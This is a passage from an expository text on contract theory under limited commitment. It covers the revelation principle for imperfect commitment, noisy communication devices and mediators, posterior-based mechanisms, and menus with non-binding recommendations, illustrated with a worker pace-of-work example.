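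The 27.5 also depends on which continuation equilibrium the parties play. Under the same wages of 5 and 20, it is also an equilibrium for both types to say "type 2". The firm then keeps its prior and sets a pace of 8, which leaves type 1 with 7.2 and type 2 with 9.3. Both types prefer this to the equilibrium with mixing. Neither would switch to saying "type 1", because that message earns a wage of only 5 and the firm never sets a pace below 5, whatever it believes. The intuitive criterion cannot rule this equilibrium out, since neither type could gain by sending the unused message.

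The firm then earns only 40 − 20 = 20. Full separation is riskier, because if everyone says "type 2" when that message pays 67.5, the firm loses 27.5. A single wage of 12.8 avoids this risk because a worker who has signed has no message to choose, and the firm earns 27.2. If the firm thinks that either type 1 workers will mix or everyone will say "type 2", it should offer 5 and 20 only when it is at least 96 percent sure of mixing.

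## Direct mechanisms in which the agent is only sometimes truthful

The contract that earns the firm 27.5 lets the worker choose between two messages, one for each type. The definition of continuation equilibrium allows more messages than that. The firm could offer her a thousand, each leading to a different wage and pace of work. To be sure that 27.5 is the most it can earn, the firm would have to rule out all of these contracts. Bester and Strausz's 2001 theorem rules them out in one step.

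### The theorem

Suppose there are n possible types, each with positive prior probability. Take any mechanism with finitely many messages and any continuation equilibrium of it that is incentive-efficient, meaning that the principal could not get more, under these terms or others, without changing some type's payoff. Then there is a direct mechanism, with n messages named after the types, that has a continuation equilibrium with three properties:

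1. Each type of agent gets the same payoff as before.
2. The principal gets at least as much as before.
3. Each type reports truthfully with positive probability.

The third property implies that reporting truthfully is optimal for the agent, since she sends only messages that are best for her. However, the probability that she reports truthfully can be anything from a small fraction to one.

The principal's favourite equilibrium, if one exists, is always incentive-efficient, so a principal looking for it needs to consider only direct contracts. The theorem preserves payoffs but not necessarily allocations, so a type may get a different mix of contractible and discretionary actions that she values equally.

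### Dropping surplus messages

Evans and Reiche set out the proof in full for a closely related setting. It begins with an equilibrium that has more messages than types. For each message m, multiply the probability with which every type sends it by a common factor λ(m) ≥ 0, and choose the factors so that each type's probabilities still add up to one:

Σ λ(m) q(m | θ) = 1 for every θ.

The result is still an equilibrium. The common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior after each message stays the same, and so does the principal's best action. Each type sends only messages she was already sending. Those messages were all best for her, so her payoff does not change and she is still willing to take part. If a factor is zero, nobody sends that message and the contract can omit it.

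A game from Bester and Strausz (2000), *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle: The Multi-Agent Case*, illustrates the step if its second agent is removed. The remaining agent is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability. The contract fixes nothing, and the principal chooses a number y after hearing the agent's message. The principal wants y to be 0 for type 1 and 2 for type 2, while type 1 wants 0.5 and type 2 wants 1.5. Each side loses the square of the distance between y and its preferred number.

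This game has an equilibrium with three messages. Type 1 says "low" or "middle" with equal probability, type 2 says "high" or "middle" with equal probability, and the principal responds to "low" with 0, "middle" with 1 and "high" with 2. Type 1 is willing to mix because 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, and type 2 is willing to mix because 1 and 2 are equally far from 1.5. Each type's payoff is −0.25.

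Setting the factor for "middle" to zero and the other two factors to 2 gives full separation. Setting the factor for "middle" to 2 and the others to zero gives pooling, in which both types say "middle". Both are equilibria, and each type still gets −0.25 in either one.

The average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, equals the prior μ. The principal can drop messages as long as the remaining posteriors still average to the prior under some weights. With two types and a prior of 1/2, at least one posterior is 1/2 or lower and at least one is 1/2 or higher, and those two are enough. With n types, a posterior is a list of n numbers that add up to one, so it is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, the prior is then an average of at most n of the posteriors. If α(m) is the new weight on message m, each type θ sends that message with probability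 α(m) p(θ | m) / μ(θ).

### Where the proof needs efficiency

Rescaling doesn't change the agent's payoffs, but it can change the principal's. In the game with three messages, the principal's payoff is −0.5. It rises to 0 if the principal drops "middle" and falls to −1 if only "middle" remains.

Let π(m) be the total probability of message m in the original equilibrium, and let V(m) be the principal's expected payoff once it has heard m. After rescaling, the principal's payoff is

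Σ λ(m) π(m) V(m),

which is linear in the factors. In the original equilibrium every factor equals 1. If a small permitted change in the factors lowered this sum, the opposite change would raise it, and the opposite change is possible because no factor is yet at zero. But an incentive-efficient equilibrium leaves no way to raise the principal's payoff while the types' payoffs stay the same. The sum must therefore be the same for all permitted factors, including those that eliminate the surplus messages.

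Put another way, efficiency implies that there is a constant c(θ) for each type such that

V(m) = Σ c(θ) p(θ | m)

after every message that the agent sends. The principal's overall payoff is then Σ μ(θ) c(θ), whichever messages remain. In the best contract for the pace of work, the constants are 20 for type 1 and 35 for type 2, which average to 27.5.

The equilibrium with "low", "middle" and "high" is inefficient, and no direct mechanism reproduces its payoff of −0.5. With two messages, the only possible outcomes are full separation and pooling. The principal could still do better than −0.5 with two messages. More generally, at least one set of permitted factors that maximizes the principal's payoff keeps at most n messages. A direct mechanism can therefore give the principal at least as high a payoff as any equilibrium, but it cannot always reproduce an inefficient one.

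### Naming the messages after types

At most n messages remain, and the principal could label them with the names of types in any order. But for truth to be an optimal answer, each type must send, with positive probability, the message that bears her own name. Evans and Reiche obtain such a labelling from the marriage theorem, a result about pairing the members of two groups. It guarantees that each message can be paired with a different type who sends it, provided that any k messages are sent by at least k types in total.

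The principal can ensure this by dropping messages until no remaining posterior is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. If k of the remaining messages came from only k − 1 types, their posteriors would be k lists with nonzero entries in only the same k − 1 positions, so one list would be a weighted sum of the rest.

If fewer than n messages remain, some types have no message of their own yet. The principal can then copy a message that such a type sends, attach the same contractible action to the copy, and name it after that type. All types who sent the original divide their probability between the two versions in the same proportion, so both lead to the same posterior and the same discretionary action. In the pooling equilibrium, for example, "middle" becomes two messages, "type 1" and "type 2", and each type picks one by tossing a coin, so each tells the truth half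 the time and the principal learns nothing.

### The programme

With the number of messages settled, the principal's problem becomes an optimisation problem of known size. Let xⱼ and yⱼ be the contractible and discretionary actions that follow the report θⱼ. The principal chooses x, y, q and p to maximise

Σᵢ μ(θᵢ) Σⱼ q(θⱼ | θᵢ) v(xⱼ, yⱼ, θᵢ)

subject to four constraints for all i and j:

1. Incentives: u(xᵢ, yᵢ, θᵢ) ≥ u(xⱼ, yⱼ, θᵢ), with equality whenever q(θⱼ | θᵢ) > 0.
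2. Participation: u(xᵢ, yᵢ, θᵢ) ≥ U(θᵢ).
3. Bayes' rule: p(θᵢ | θⱼ) Σₖ μ(θₖ) q(θⱼ | θₖ) = μ(θᵢ) q(θⱼ | θᵢ).
4. Ex post optimality: yⱼ maximises Σᵢ p(θᵢ | θⱼ) v(xⱼ, y, θᵢ) over the actions y that are feasible given xⱼ.

The incentive and participation constraints contain the same inequalities as an ordinary problem with full commitment. The new requirement is that a type who sometimes tells a particular lie must be indifferent between telling the truth and telling that lie, so the corresponding incentive constraint holds with equality. Since each type tells the truth with positive probability, every message is sent with positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines the beliefs after each one.

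The discretionary action y can be a pace of work, but it can also be the probability of an audit. Bester and Strausz mention a model of this kind by Fahad Khalil, in which the principal cannot commit to auditing the agent. In a longer relationship, y can be the next contract.

### Why the programme is hard to solve

With n types there are n(n − 1) incentive constraints, one for each lie that each type could tell. Under full commitment, economists can usually discard most of them if extra work always costs a more efficient type less (a single-crossing condition). The principal lowers each payment until the constraint against imitating the next less efficient type binds (holds with equality), and the other constraints then hold automatically.

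Single crossing does not give this guarantee when the principal hears the agent directly and keeps some discretion. The payments must then deter some lies and make others exactly as attractive as the truth, as they do for the inefficient type in the pace-of-work contract. Laffont and Tirole warned, in a passage that Bester and Strausz quote, that "any incentive constraint could turn out to be binding at the optimum".

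An economist may therefore have to try every combination of binding and slack incentive constraints. With two types there are 2 constraints and 4 combinations, with three there are 6 and 64, and with four there are 12 and 4,096. Many combinations are easy to dismiss in a particular model, but the theorem does not identify which ones.

Small adjustments to a trial solution may not help either. The equality requirement applies whenever a type tells a given lie with any positive probability, which is why even occasional lying was so costly to the firm in the pace-of-work example. One has to solve separately for each pattern of lies and then compare the results.

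### Many types, inefficient outcomes and noise

Han and Xiong call the 2001 theorem the key breakthrough in the study of imperfect commitment, but its proof relies on counting types, so it does not extend to some common models, such as those in which a worker's ability can be any number in an interval. Han and Xiong avoid this restriction by using menus with recommendations instead of reports of types.

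Restricting attention to efficient equilibria is harmless for a principal who contracts once and expects its favourite equilibrium to be played. Doval and Skreta's objection to this restriction concerns relationships with no final period.

The theorem also assumes that the principal sees exactly what the agent sends. Doval and Skreta point out that most work on limited commitment since Laffont and Tirole has made the same assumption. Without this assumption, a device that garbles the agent's report can restore full truth-telling and raise the firm's payoff above 27.5.

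### An uninformed second agent

The theorem also assumes a single agent, and Bester and Strausz built their 2000 example to show that it can fail with two, even if only one of them has private information. They add agent 2 to the game whose messages are "low", "middle" and "high". Agent 2 has no private information and sends no messages, but she wants y to be 1, and her loss is ten times the squared distance between y and 1.

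Her presence does not affect how the others play, so the same three equilibria remain. Their payoffs follow from the payoff functions:

| Equilibrium | Each type of agent 1 | Principal | Agent 2 | Principal and agent 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation, two messages | −0.25 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Partial separation, three messages | −0.25 | −0.5 | −5 | −5.5 |
| Pooling, two messages | −0.25 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

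Agent 1 has two types, so a direct mechanism gives her two messages. Full separation leaves agent 2 worse off than in the equilibrium that uses three messages, and pooling leaves the principal worse off. No equilibrium with two messages leaves everyone at least as well off as the one with three.

The proof fails at the step that uses efficiency. With one agent, the equilibrium with three messages was inefficient, because dropping "middle" helped the principal and hurt nobody. Now the same change lowers agent 2's payoff by a further 5. The equilibrium with three messages is therefore efficient, even though the principal's payoff is not constant across the permitted factors.

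Evans and Reiche reply that the failure depends on ruling out payments between the parties. Suppose that agent 2 can pay the principal a fixed sum when they sign the contract, before agent 1 sends any message. With a payment between 0.5 and 5, the principal and agent 2 are both at least as well off in the pooling equilibrium as in the equilibrium with three messages, and the payment does not affect agent 1. It requires little commitment, since it does not depend on anything that happens later.

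They prove that the result holds generally when one agent has private information and everyone's payoff is linear in money. With payments available, efficiency means that no other equilibrium raises the combined payoff of the principal and agent 2 while leaving each type of agent 1 with the same payoff. The proof still works when this combined payoff replaces the principal's payoff. A payment at the start then divides the total so that nobody loses. The argument also covers any number of uninformed agents.

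### Two agents with private information

Even with payments, the theorem fails when two agents have private information. Evans and Reiche show this with an example in which agents 1 and 2 are each type a or type b, independently and with equal probability. The principal has six actions and cannot commit to any of them. Four are "specific" and correspond to a type for each agent, while the other two are "cautious" and correspond to a type for agent 2 only.

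A specific action gives the principal 1 if it names both types correctly, −1 if it is right about agent 2 but wrong about agent 1, and 0 if it is wrong about agent 2. A cautious action gives the principal 3/4 if it is right about agent 2 and 0 otherwise. So a principal who knows agent 2's type chooses a specific action only when at least 7/8 sure of agent 1's type.

Agent 2 has a reason to be honest only if the principal is sometimes cautious. A specific action gives her 1 if it names her as b and 0 if it names her as a, whatever her true type. A cautious action gives her 0 if it names her correctly and −2 if it does not. If the principal is cautious with probability c, an agent of type a who claims to be b gains 1 − c from the specific actions and loses 2c from the cautious ones. She is therefore honest if c is at least 1/3.

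But caution lowers the three parties' total expected payoff, which is 2 − 3c/4 in the equilibria that matter here if agent 2 is honest and agent 1 uses her best messages. The parties would like the principal to be cautious just often enough to keep agent 2 honest, and the principal is cautious only when agent 1 has left it unsure of her type.

Evans and Reiche give agent 1 three messages, one for each type and one neutral. Each type sends her own message half the time and the neutral message otherwise. The principal is cautious only after the neutral message, so c = 1/2 and the total payoff is 13/8.

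With only two messages, agent 1 has to create the uncertainty by having one type send the other's message at least some of the time. For the principal to be cautious after a message that type a always sends, type b must send it with probability at least 1/7. The principal is then cautious at least 4/7 of the time, and the total is at most 11/7, or about 1.57. In every other equilibrium with two messages for each agent, the total is at most 1.5. Payments made before the agents learn their types can redistribute these totals but cannot raise them to 1.625, so at least one party must be worse off than with three messages.

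## Putting noise between the agent and the principal

The neutral message in Evans and Reiche's example is useful because it leaves the principal unsure of agent 1's type. In every contract so far, the agent had to create this doubt herself, which she does only if her messages are equally good for her. A communication device can create the doubt instead. The agent reports privately to the device, which sends the principal a message that depends partly on the report and partly on chance.

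### Equilibrium with a device

A device consists of a set R of possible reports, a set M of messages, and a probability β(m | r) that message m follows report r. Bester and Strausz make these rules part of the contract. Both sides can verify the message, so the contract can attach a contractible action G(m) to it, but the principal never sees the report. The principal's action after each message must still be best given its beliefs, but the other two conditions for a continuation equilibrium change:

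1. Each type sends only reports that are best for her on average. If q(r | θ) > 0, then r maximises Σₘ β(m | r) u(G(m), y(m), θ).
2. Beliefs allow for both the agent's strategy and the noise. If type θ generates message m with total probability b(m | θ) = Σᵣ q(r | θ) β(m | r), then p(θ | m) Σ μ(θ′) b(m | θ′) = μ(θ) b(m | θ).

If the device passes on every report unchanged, these reduce to the conditions for direct communication.

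With a device, the principal can again restrict attention to equilibria in which the agent always reports her type honestly. Take any equilibrium and replace its device with one that asks for the agent's type and, when she reports θ, sends message m with probability b(m | θ). The new device does the randomising that the agent used to do. If she is honest, each type generates every message as often as before, so the principal's beliefs and actions stay the same. If she claims to be another type, she gets the lottery over messages that the other type's old strategy produced. She could have gotten that lottery in the original equilibrium by copying that strategy and would not have gained from it, so she does not gain from lying now.

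This is the reasoning behind Myerson's mediator, and it works here despite the principal's discretion because the principal hears only the garbled message.

Myerson (1982) and Forges (1986) developed the general version, called communication equilibrium. Players report privately to an uninformed mediator, who privately recommends an action to each of them (Dai and Merotto, 2026, *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*). One can assume without loss of generality that everyone reports honestly and follows the recommendation. When the same player both reports and acts, the analysis also has to rule out double deviations, in which she lies and then disobeys. This problem does not arise with one principal and one agent, because the agent only reports and the principal only acts.

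### The pace of work with a garbled report

In the outcome that earned the firm 27.5, type 1, the inefficient worker, said "type 2" half the time. A device can reproduce this outcome exactly with both types reporting honestly, by turning half of the "type 1" reports into the message "type 2".

But the firm no longer needs to pay wages of 5 and 20. Type 1 does not choose the message, so she need not be indifferent between the two and only has to break even on average. Her cost is 5 after "type 1" and 20 after "type 2", so she accepts any pair of wages that averages 12.5. The firm can pay 6.25 after "type 1" and 18.75 after "type 2", which leaves her 1.25 ahead half the time and 1.25 behind the other half. A type 2 worker gets 2.08 after either message, so she has no reason to lie. The firm pays 1.25 more to a quarter of the workers and 1.25 less to the rest, and its payoff rises to 28.125.

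The firm can then adjust the noise. A small amount costs little, unlike occasional lying by the worker. If the noise turns one "type 1" report in twenty into "type 2", the firm already earns about 27.7.

In the optimum that Bester and Strausz calculate, the device never alters a report of "type 2", and it turns a report of "type 1" into "type 2" with probability 35/172, or about one time in five. After the message "type 2", the posterior probability of type 1 is 35/207, or about 0.17, and the firm sets a pace of 345/26, or about 13.3. The firm's payoff is 71645/2496, or about 28.70.

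| Contract | Type 1 workers behind "type 2" | Paces | Wages | Type 2's payoff | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker mixes | 50% | 5 and 10 | 5 and 20 | 3.33 | 27.5 |
| Device, same noise | 50% | 5 and 10 | 6.25 and 18.75 | 2.08 | 28.1 |
| Device, best noise | 20% | 5 and 13.3 | 6.02 and 31.20 | 1.86 | 28.7 |

Under the best device, type 1 gains about 1.02 when the message is "type 1" and loses about 4.01 when it is "type 2". The first message is about four times as likely, so her expected payoff is zero. She has to accept the job before she learns which message the firm will receive. If she could quit afterwards, she would leave whenever the message was "type 2".

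These wages would not work without the device, because type 1 would then choose the message herself. She would always choose "type 1", and the firm would learn everything. With the device, the efficient worker is indifferent, as she is under full commitment.

### Noise that the agent would not produce herself

Mitusch and Strausz (2004), in *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment*, explain why a mediator is better at revealing part of the agent's information than the agent is. An agent who reports to a mediator only has to prefer the lottery meant for her type to those meant for other types, and does not have to be indifferent between the outcomes. They show this in a cheap-talk model with two types, so the advantage does not depend on adjusting wages.

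In an invented example, the agent is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. The principal wants a decision of 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2, while type 1 wants 0.6 and type 2 wants 0.8. Each side loses the square of the distance between the decision and the one it prefers. Type 1 would rather be taken for type 2, since 1 is closer to 0.6 than 0 is, so fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

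Partial honesty also fails. Suppose type 1 mixed between two messages. Type 2 would strictly prefer the message that led to the higher decision, so only type 1 would send the other, and the principal would respond to it with 0. Type 1 would then be indifferent only if the higher decision were 1.2, but the principal never goes above 1. If type 2 mixed instead, the decisions would have to be 1 and 0.6. These decisions equal the posterior probabilities of type 2, which must average to the prior of 0.5, and they can't because both exceed it. Direct talk therefore conveys no information, and the principal chooses 0.5 and expects a loss of 0.25.

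Now suppose a mediator says "low" after every report of type 1 and after a quarter of the reports of type 2, and "high" otherwise. Out of 400 agents, 200 of type 1 and 50 of type 2 receive "low", so the principal chooses 50/250 = 0.2 after "low" and 1 after "high". Type 1 is indifferent between the two decisions, because both are 0.4 away from what she wants. Type 2 strictly prefers 1 and reports honestly because this gives her a three-in-four chance of it. The principal's expected loss falls to 0.1. Without the mediator, type 2 would have to choose to say "low" a quarter of the time, which she would never do.

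Whether a mediator helps depends on how likely a conflict of interest is. In this example, only type 1's interests conflict with the principal's. If the probability that the agent is type 1 is below 0.4, she can convey some information by talking to the principal directly. Between 0.4 and 0.8, she can convey information only through a mediator, and above 0.8 she cannot convey any even with a mediator. Mitusch and Strausz find the same three ranges in their general model. The value of mediation first rises with the probability of conflict and eventually falls to zero. They also argue that their results hold when the principal and agent can talk for several rounds.

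### Fewer constraints and a limited number of messages

The paper on noisy communication, which Bester and Strausz published in its final form in 2007, removes the need to try every combination of binding incentive constraints when payments enter both sides' payoffs linearly and the agent's preferences satisfy single crossing. Apart from the payment, type i's payoff must take the form

zᵢ φ(x, y) + ψ(x, y),

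where φ always has the same sign and the numbers zᵢ are ordered so that each type finds a larger |φ| less costly, or more valuable, than the type before her. In the pace-of-work example, φ = −y², ψ = 0, z₁ = 1/5 and z₂ = 1/6.

With n types, there are n² incentive and participation constraints in all. Bester and Strausz replace them with 2n − 1:

1. There are n downward constraints. Each type must weakly prefer her own report to that of the next less efficient type, and the least efficient type must be willing to take part.
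2. There are n − 1 monotonicity constraints. The average of |φ| over the messages that follow a type's report must be at least as high as the average for the type before her.

With four types, this reduces 16 constraints to 7. In the pace-of-work example, monotonicity requires the average of y² to be at least as high for type 2 as for type 1. Under the best device, this average is about 176 for type 2 and 56 for type 1.

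If we add the incentive constraints that stop two neighbouring types from imitating each other, the payments and ψ cancel, leaving the monotonicity condition on |φ|. The downward constraints all bind at the optimum, because otherwise the principal could lower a payment. When they bind and monotonicity holds, no type gains from any other lie. The proof is almost the same as under full commitment, with averages over messages in place of fixed actions.

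The number of messages is also limited. The proof rescales the messages, as the proof for direct mechanisms does. But the agent now prefers some messages to others, so changing their frequencies changes the agent's payoff from each report. Payments can make up the difference in the downward constraints. The remaining conditions are that each type's probabilities add up to one, which gives n conditions, and that any binding monotonicity constraints hold. A linear programme of this kind has a solution with no more messages than conditions.

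So n messages are enough if no monotonicity constraint binds, and 2n − 1 are always enough. Bester and Strausz suggest first solving the problem with n messages and ignoring monotonicity. If the solution violates monotonicity, they suggest adding a binding monotonicity constraint and another message, then solving again. The pace-of-work example has two types and no binding monotonicity constraint, so two messages suffice and the firm could not earn more than 28.70 with a more elaborate device.

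### Posteriors as messages

In the general theory of communication equilibrium, the mediator's message can be the recommended action. That works less well when the discretionary action is itself a future contract, because a recommendation would then have to describe contracts that contain further recommendations. Doval and Skreta instead use the principal's posterior belief about the agent's type as the message. In their canonical mechanism, the agent reports her type, and the device announces a probability distribution over types. In equilibrium, a principal who applies Bayes' rule after seeing the announcement arrives at exactly that distribution.

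The mechanism consists of a disclosure rule β, which gives the probability β(p | θ) that report θ leads to posterior p, and an allocation rule, which gives a contractible action x(p), possibly random, for each posterior. The contractible action depends on the report only through p. The principal sees x, so if x varied with the type in any other way, it would reveal information about the agent's type beyond what is in p. The principal therefore has to learn more about the agent's type to tailor x more closely to it.

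Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this form can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of every mechanism with private reports and public messages, with the agent taking part and reporting honestly. If two messages lead to the same posterior but different contractible actions, the canonical mechanism merges them and randomises over the actions. If they lead to different later play, a public random signal can coordinate it. The result needs neither single crossing nor payments, and unlike the 2001 theorem, it also covers equilibria that are not incentive-efficient. They also extend it to a continuum of types.

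For a single contract with finitely many types and posteriors, let y(p) be a best action for the principal at belief p. The mechanism then has to satisfy three constraints:

1. Truth-telling: Σₚ β(p | θ) u(x(p), y(p), θ) ≥ Σₚ β(p | θ′) u(x(p), y(p), θ) for all types θ and θ′.
2. Participation: Σₚ β(p | θ) u(x(p), y(p), θ) ≥ U(θ) for every type θ.
3. Bayes plausibility: p(θ) τ(p) = μ(θ) β(p | θ) for every θ and p, where τ(p) = Σ μ(θ′) β(p | θ′) is the total probability of posterior p.

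The third constraint implies that the posteriors average to the prior, as they do with direct communication. Conversely, any set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some device, and β(p | θ) = τ(p) p(θ)/μ(θ) gives its probabilities.

Suppose the pace-of-work firm wants its posterior probability that the worker is type 1 to be either 1 or 1/5. The posteriors must average to the prior of 1/2, so the probability t of the posterior 1 satisfies t + (1 − t)/5 = 1/2, which gives t = 3/8. A report of "type 1" must then lead to the posterior 1 with probability (3/8 × 1)/(1/2) = 3/4 and to 1/5 otherwise. A report of "type 2" always leads to 1/5. No device could produce only the posteriors 0.6 and 0.9, since both are above the prior.

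The firm can now choose posteriors directly. It has to leave type 2 a rent that makes her willing to report honestly. As under full commitment, this rent equals y²/30, now averaged over the paces that type 1 faces. If the firm counts the rent as a cost of employing type 1, its expected payoff at posterior p, where p is the probability of type 1, is

F(p) = p(10y − y² − y²/5 − y²/30) + (1 − p)(10y − y²/4 − y²/6), with y = 20/(1 + 3p).

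| Posterior probability of type 1 | Pace | F(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 0.17 | 13.3 | 35.0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 19.2 |

The firm's payoff is the average of F over the posteriors it induces. Keeping the prior gives 27.2, the payoff from a single wage. Splitting the prior equally between 0 and 1 gives 26.25, the payoff from full separation. The device with posteriors 1 and 1/5 gives 3/8 × 19.17 + 5/8 × 34.38, or about 28.67. Lowering the posterior of 1/5 to 35/207 gives the best payoff, 28.70. The line through the graph of F at 35/207 and 1 lies on or above F at every posterior, so no other split does better.

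### Can the principal stay ignorant?

All of this assumes that the principal does not see the report. Han and Xiong object that this requires extra commitment power, which the principal may not have. A firm that cannot commit to a pace of work may also be unable to commit to not reading the report.

In the pace-of-work example, if workers report honestly under the best device, a firm that secretly reads the reports can set a pace of 5 for every type 1 worker and 20 for every type 2 worker. It then gains about 12.6 per worker, roughly ten times what the device adds to its payoff, so it would have a reason to bribe a mediator for the reports. A type 2 worker who expected the firm to read her report would stop reporting honestly. Admitting her type would earn her 31.2 for work that costs her 66.7, while claiming to be type 1 would earn her an average of 11.1 for work that costs her 4.2.

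The worker is less able to undermine the device. Once the message has fixed her wage, a type 1 worker at a pace of 13.3 would like to tell the firm it has misjudged her. But a type 2 worker would also prefer a slower pace and make the same claim, so the firm has no reason to believe either.

One advantage of using a mediator is that it can be easier for a principal to avoid learning something than to refrain from acting on it. A firm that promises a moderate pace has to keep the promise every day, and no court can check it. But it can hand the interviews to an outsider before any worker has spoken. Mitusch and Strausz argue that economists should expect contracting parties to use mediators if they gain from them, and suggest that several institutions already play this role, including dispute-resolution centres, consultants within firms, lawyers who stand between a defendant and a court, and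 regulatory agencies that stand between a company and its government. *Mediated audits* applies the idea to a principal who decides whether to audit after a contract has been carried out. The agent reports to a mediator, who draws a contract from a lottery that depends on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it knows as little as possible when it decides whether to audit.

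These examples make it plausible that third parties filter information, but not that they randomise in the right proportions. A worker who receives an unfavourable message cannot tell whether the device followed its rules, because a one-in-five chance is hard to verify from a single case.

Sometimes a principal can get the noise from coarse records, without a mediator. Doval and Skreta describe a seller who charges some buyers a price at which they receive the good only with a certain probability. The seller records only whether a sale took place, so a buyer who wanted the good but missed out looks the same as one who was not interested, and the seller learns less from a failed sale. In their two-period model with a continuum of valuations, a patient enough seller can do better this way than with the best posted prices. But in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and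 Skreta (2019) find that noise does not help when there are two possible valuations and no final period. Posted prices are then optimal even though the seller can design what it observes.

A mediator can also be useful in the analysis even if no real contract would include one. Dai and Merotto note that the mediator need not be a literal third party, since communication equilibrium covers any outcome the players could reach by talking among themselves. The best payoff with a mediator is therefore an upper limit on what direct communication can achieve, and in some models the limit can be reached without one. Strausz (2005), in *Interim Information in Long Term Contracts*, studies a principal who receives a private signal about the agent's type partway through the relationship and cannot commit to revealing it. Strausz solves the problem with a mediator and then shows that an ordinary contract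 achieves the same outcome.

In an early version of their paper, from 2019, Doval and Skreta give conditions under which a plain menu, from which the agent chooses in full view of the principal, can replace the device. Such a menu cannot replace the best device in the pace-of-work example, because type 1 strictly prefers one of the two messages.

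## Menus with non-binding recommendations

When a contract fixes every decision, a plain menu works as well as any other procedure because the agent's choice settles the outcome. A principal that keeps some discretion also infers something from that choice, and a menu of contractible actions may give the agent too few ways to inform the principal. Han and Xiong solve this by letting the agent add a non-binding recommendation about the decision the contract leaves open.

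### Why a plain menu is too coarse

Suppose a firm pays every worker the same wage and assigns each one to the day or night shift at its own discretion. Some workers do better by day and others by night, and both the firm and the worker want her on the shift that suits her. If she can say "day" or "night", the firm therefore has good reason to believe her. The wage is the same either way, but the firm forms different beliefs about her and so assigns different shifts. A menu that lists only wages has a single item, so a worker who picks it reveals nothing.

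In the earlier cheap-talk example, the agent needs two messages, "low" and "high". Since nothing is contractible, a plain menu again has only one item, so the principal would choose 0.5 in every state, as it does when the agent babbles. Its expected loss would more than double.

In other contracts a plain menu is enough. When the firm pays 75 for "fast" and 60 for "slow", a worker who picks the wage of 75 conveys the same information as one who says "fast". The plain menu fails only when an equilibrium pairs the same contractible action with two or more discretionary actions.

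### The menu and the recommendation

In a menu with recommendations, the principal chooses a non-empty set L of contractible actions. The agent picks an action x from L and recommends a discretionary action y. She may recommend anything in F(x), the set of discretionary actions that remain feasible once the contract has fixed x. The messages and the rule are therefore

M = {(x, y) : x ∈ L, y ∈ F(x)} and G(x, y) = x.

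The principal must carry out x but may ignore y. The firm with two shifts would offer one wage and let the worker name a shift. The principal in the cheap-talk example would let the agent name a number but offer no choice of x.

An earlier paper, *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023), describes a similar contract for several principals. The agent chooses one of several sets of actions, such as {a, b}, {c, d, e} or {f, g, h}, and for some sets she must also recommend an action from the chosen set. Her choice of set limits what the principal can do, as the choice of x does here, but her recommendation is not binding.

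The number of contracts is small because the principal decides only which contractible actions to offer. In one of Han and Xiong's examples, one of the two contractible actions leaves two discretionary actions feasible and the other leaves three, so there are five feasible pairs. The principal can offer the first contractible action, the second or both, which gives three menus with recommendations. If the principal could also leave out some of the recommendations, any non-empty set of the five pairs would be a possible contract, giving 2⁵ − 1 = 31 contracts.

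Without a restriction of this kind, the problem of finding the best contract is not well posed. A message can be any object, so a set of all possible contracts would require a set of all possible message sets, which does not exist in set theory. Han and Xiong point out that Myerson faced the same difficulty with auctions in 1981 and avoided it by showing that direct mechanisms can replace every auction format.

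### Recoding an arbitrary contract

Han and Xiong prove that menus with recommendations can stand in for every contract here. They begin with any mechanism G: M → X and any continuation equilibrium of it, and build a menu that gives every type the same allocation:

1. The new menu offers every contractible action that the old contract could produce, with all the feasible recommendations for each.
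2. An agent who would have sent message m now sends the pair (G(m), y(m)), which is what m used to bring about. She sends each pair as often as she sent the messages that led to it.
3. After a pair that arises in this way, the principal follows the recommendation. Its belief is the average of its old beliefs after the messages that led to the pair, weighted by how often the agent sent them.
4. After any other pair (x, y), the principal ignores the recommendation. It takes some old message that led to x, and copies the belief and the discretionary action that used to follow that message.

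The new menu can reproduce the equilibrium of the 75-and-60 contract in which fast workers mix. A fast worker chooses 75 and recommends 40 tasks with probability 2/3, and otherwise chooses 60 and recommends 25. A slow worker always chooses 60 and recommends 25. If a worker chose 60 and recommended 10 tasks, the firm would treat her as though she had said "slow" and assign 25, so she would gain nothing.

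Step 3 merges messages that led to the same outcome, even if they led to different beliefs. Suppose a firm can assign only a light or a heavy workload, and prefers the heavy one whenever the worker is fast with probability at least 1/2. Workers who send the message "very fast" or "fairly fast" earn the same wage. The firm's posterior that the worker is fast is 0.9 after the first message and 0.6 after the second, so it assigns the heavy workload in both cases. If workers send the two messages equally often, the posterior after the merged message is 0.75, and the firm still prefers the heavy workload.

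This holds in general because the principal's expected payoff is linear in its beliefs. If y does at least as well as y′ under each of the old beliefs, it also does at least as well under any average of them. With infinitely many messages, the proof needs technical conditions to ensure that the selection in step 4 is possible and the averaged beliefs are well defined. Finite contracts satisfy these conditions automatically.

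The recoding does not depend on the number of types or on the equilibrium being efficient. It can therefore reproduce the inefficient equilibrium with the messages "low", "middle" and "high", by having the agent recommend 0, 1 or 2 instead. No direct mechanism with two messages can reproduce that equilibrium.

### Why the principal follows the advice

The principal follows a recommendation only because the recommended action is its best reply to what it learns from the recommendation. In the cheap-talk example, an agent who observes 0.2 would like a decision of 0.3, but she recommends 0.15, the decision the principal used to make after the message "low". If the principal followed every recommendation, the agent would always recommend the state plus 0.1. The principal could then work out the state and would choose a decision 0.1 below the recommended one.

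The agent therefore recommends the action she likes best among those that the principal is prepared to take. This makes it possible to test an allocation without mentioning messages at all. Let z(x, y | θ) be the probability that type θ receives the pair (x, y). With finitely many types and pairs, some contract has a continuation equilibrium with this allocation if and only if three conditions hold:

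1. Each type's expected payoff is at least U(θ), the value of her outside option.
2. If type θ receives a pair with positive probability, she likes it at least as much as every other pair that any type receives.
3. For every pair (x, y) that some type receives, and for every feasible y′,

Σ μ(θ) z(x, y | θ) [v(x, y, θ) − v(x, y′, θ)] ≥ 0.

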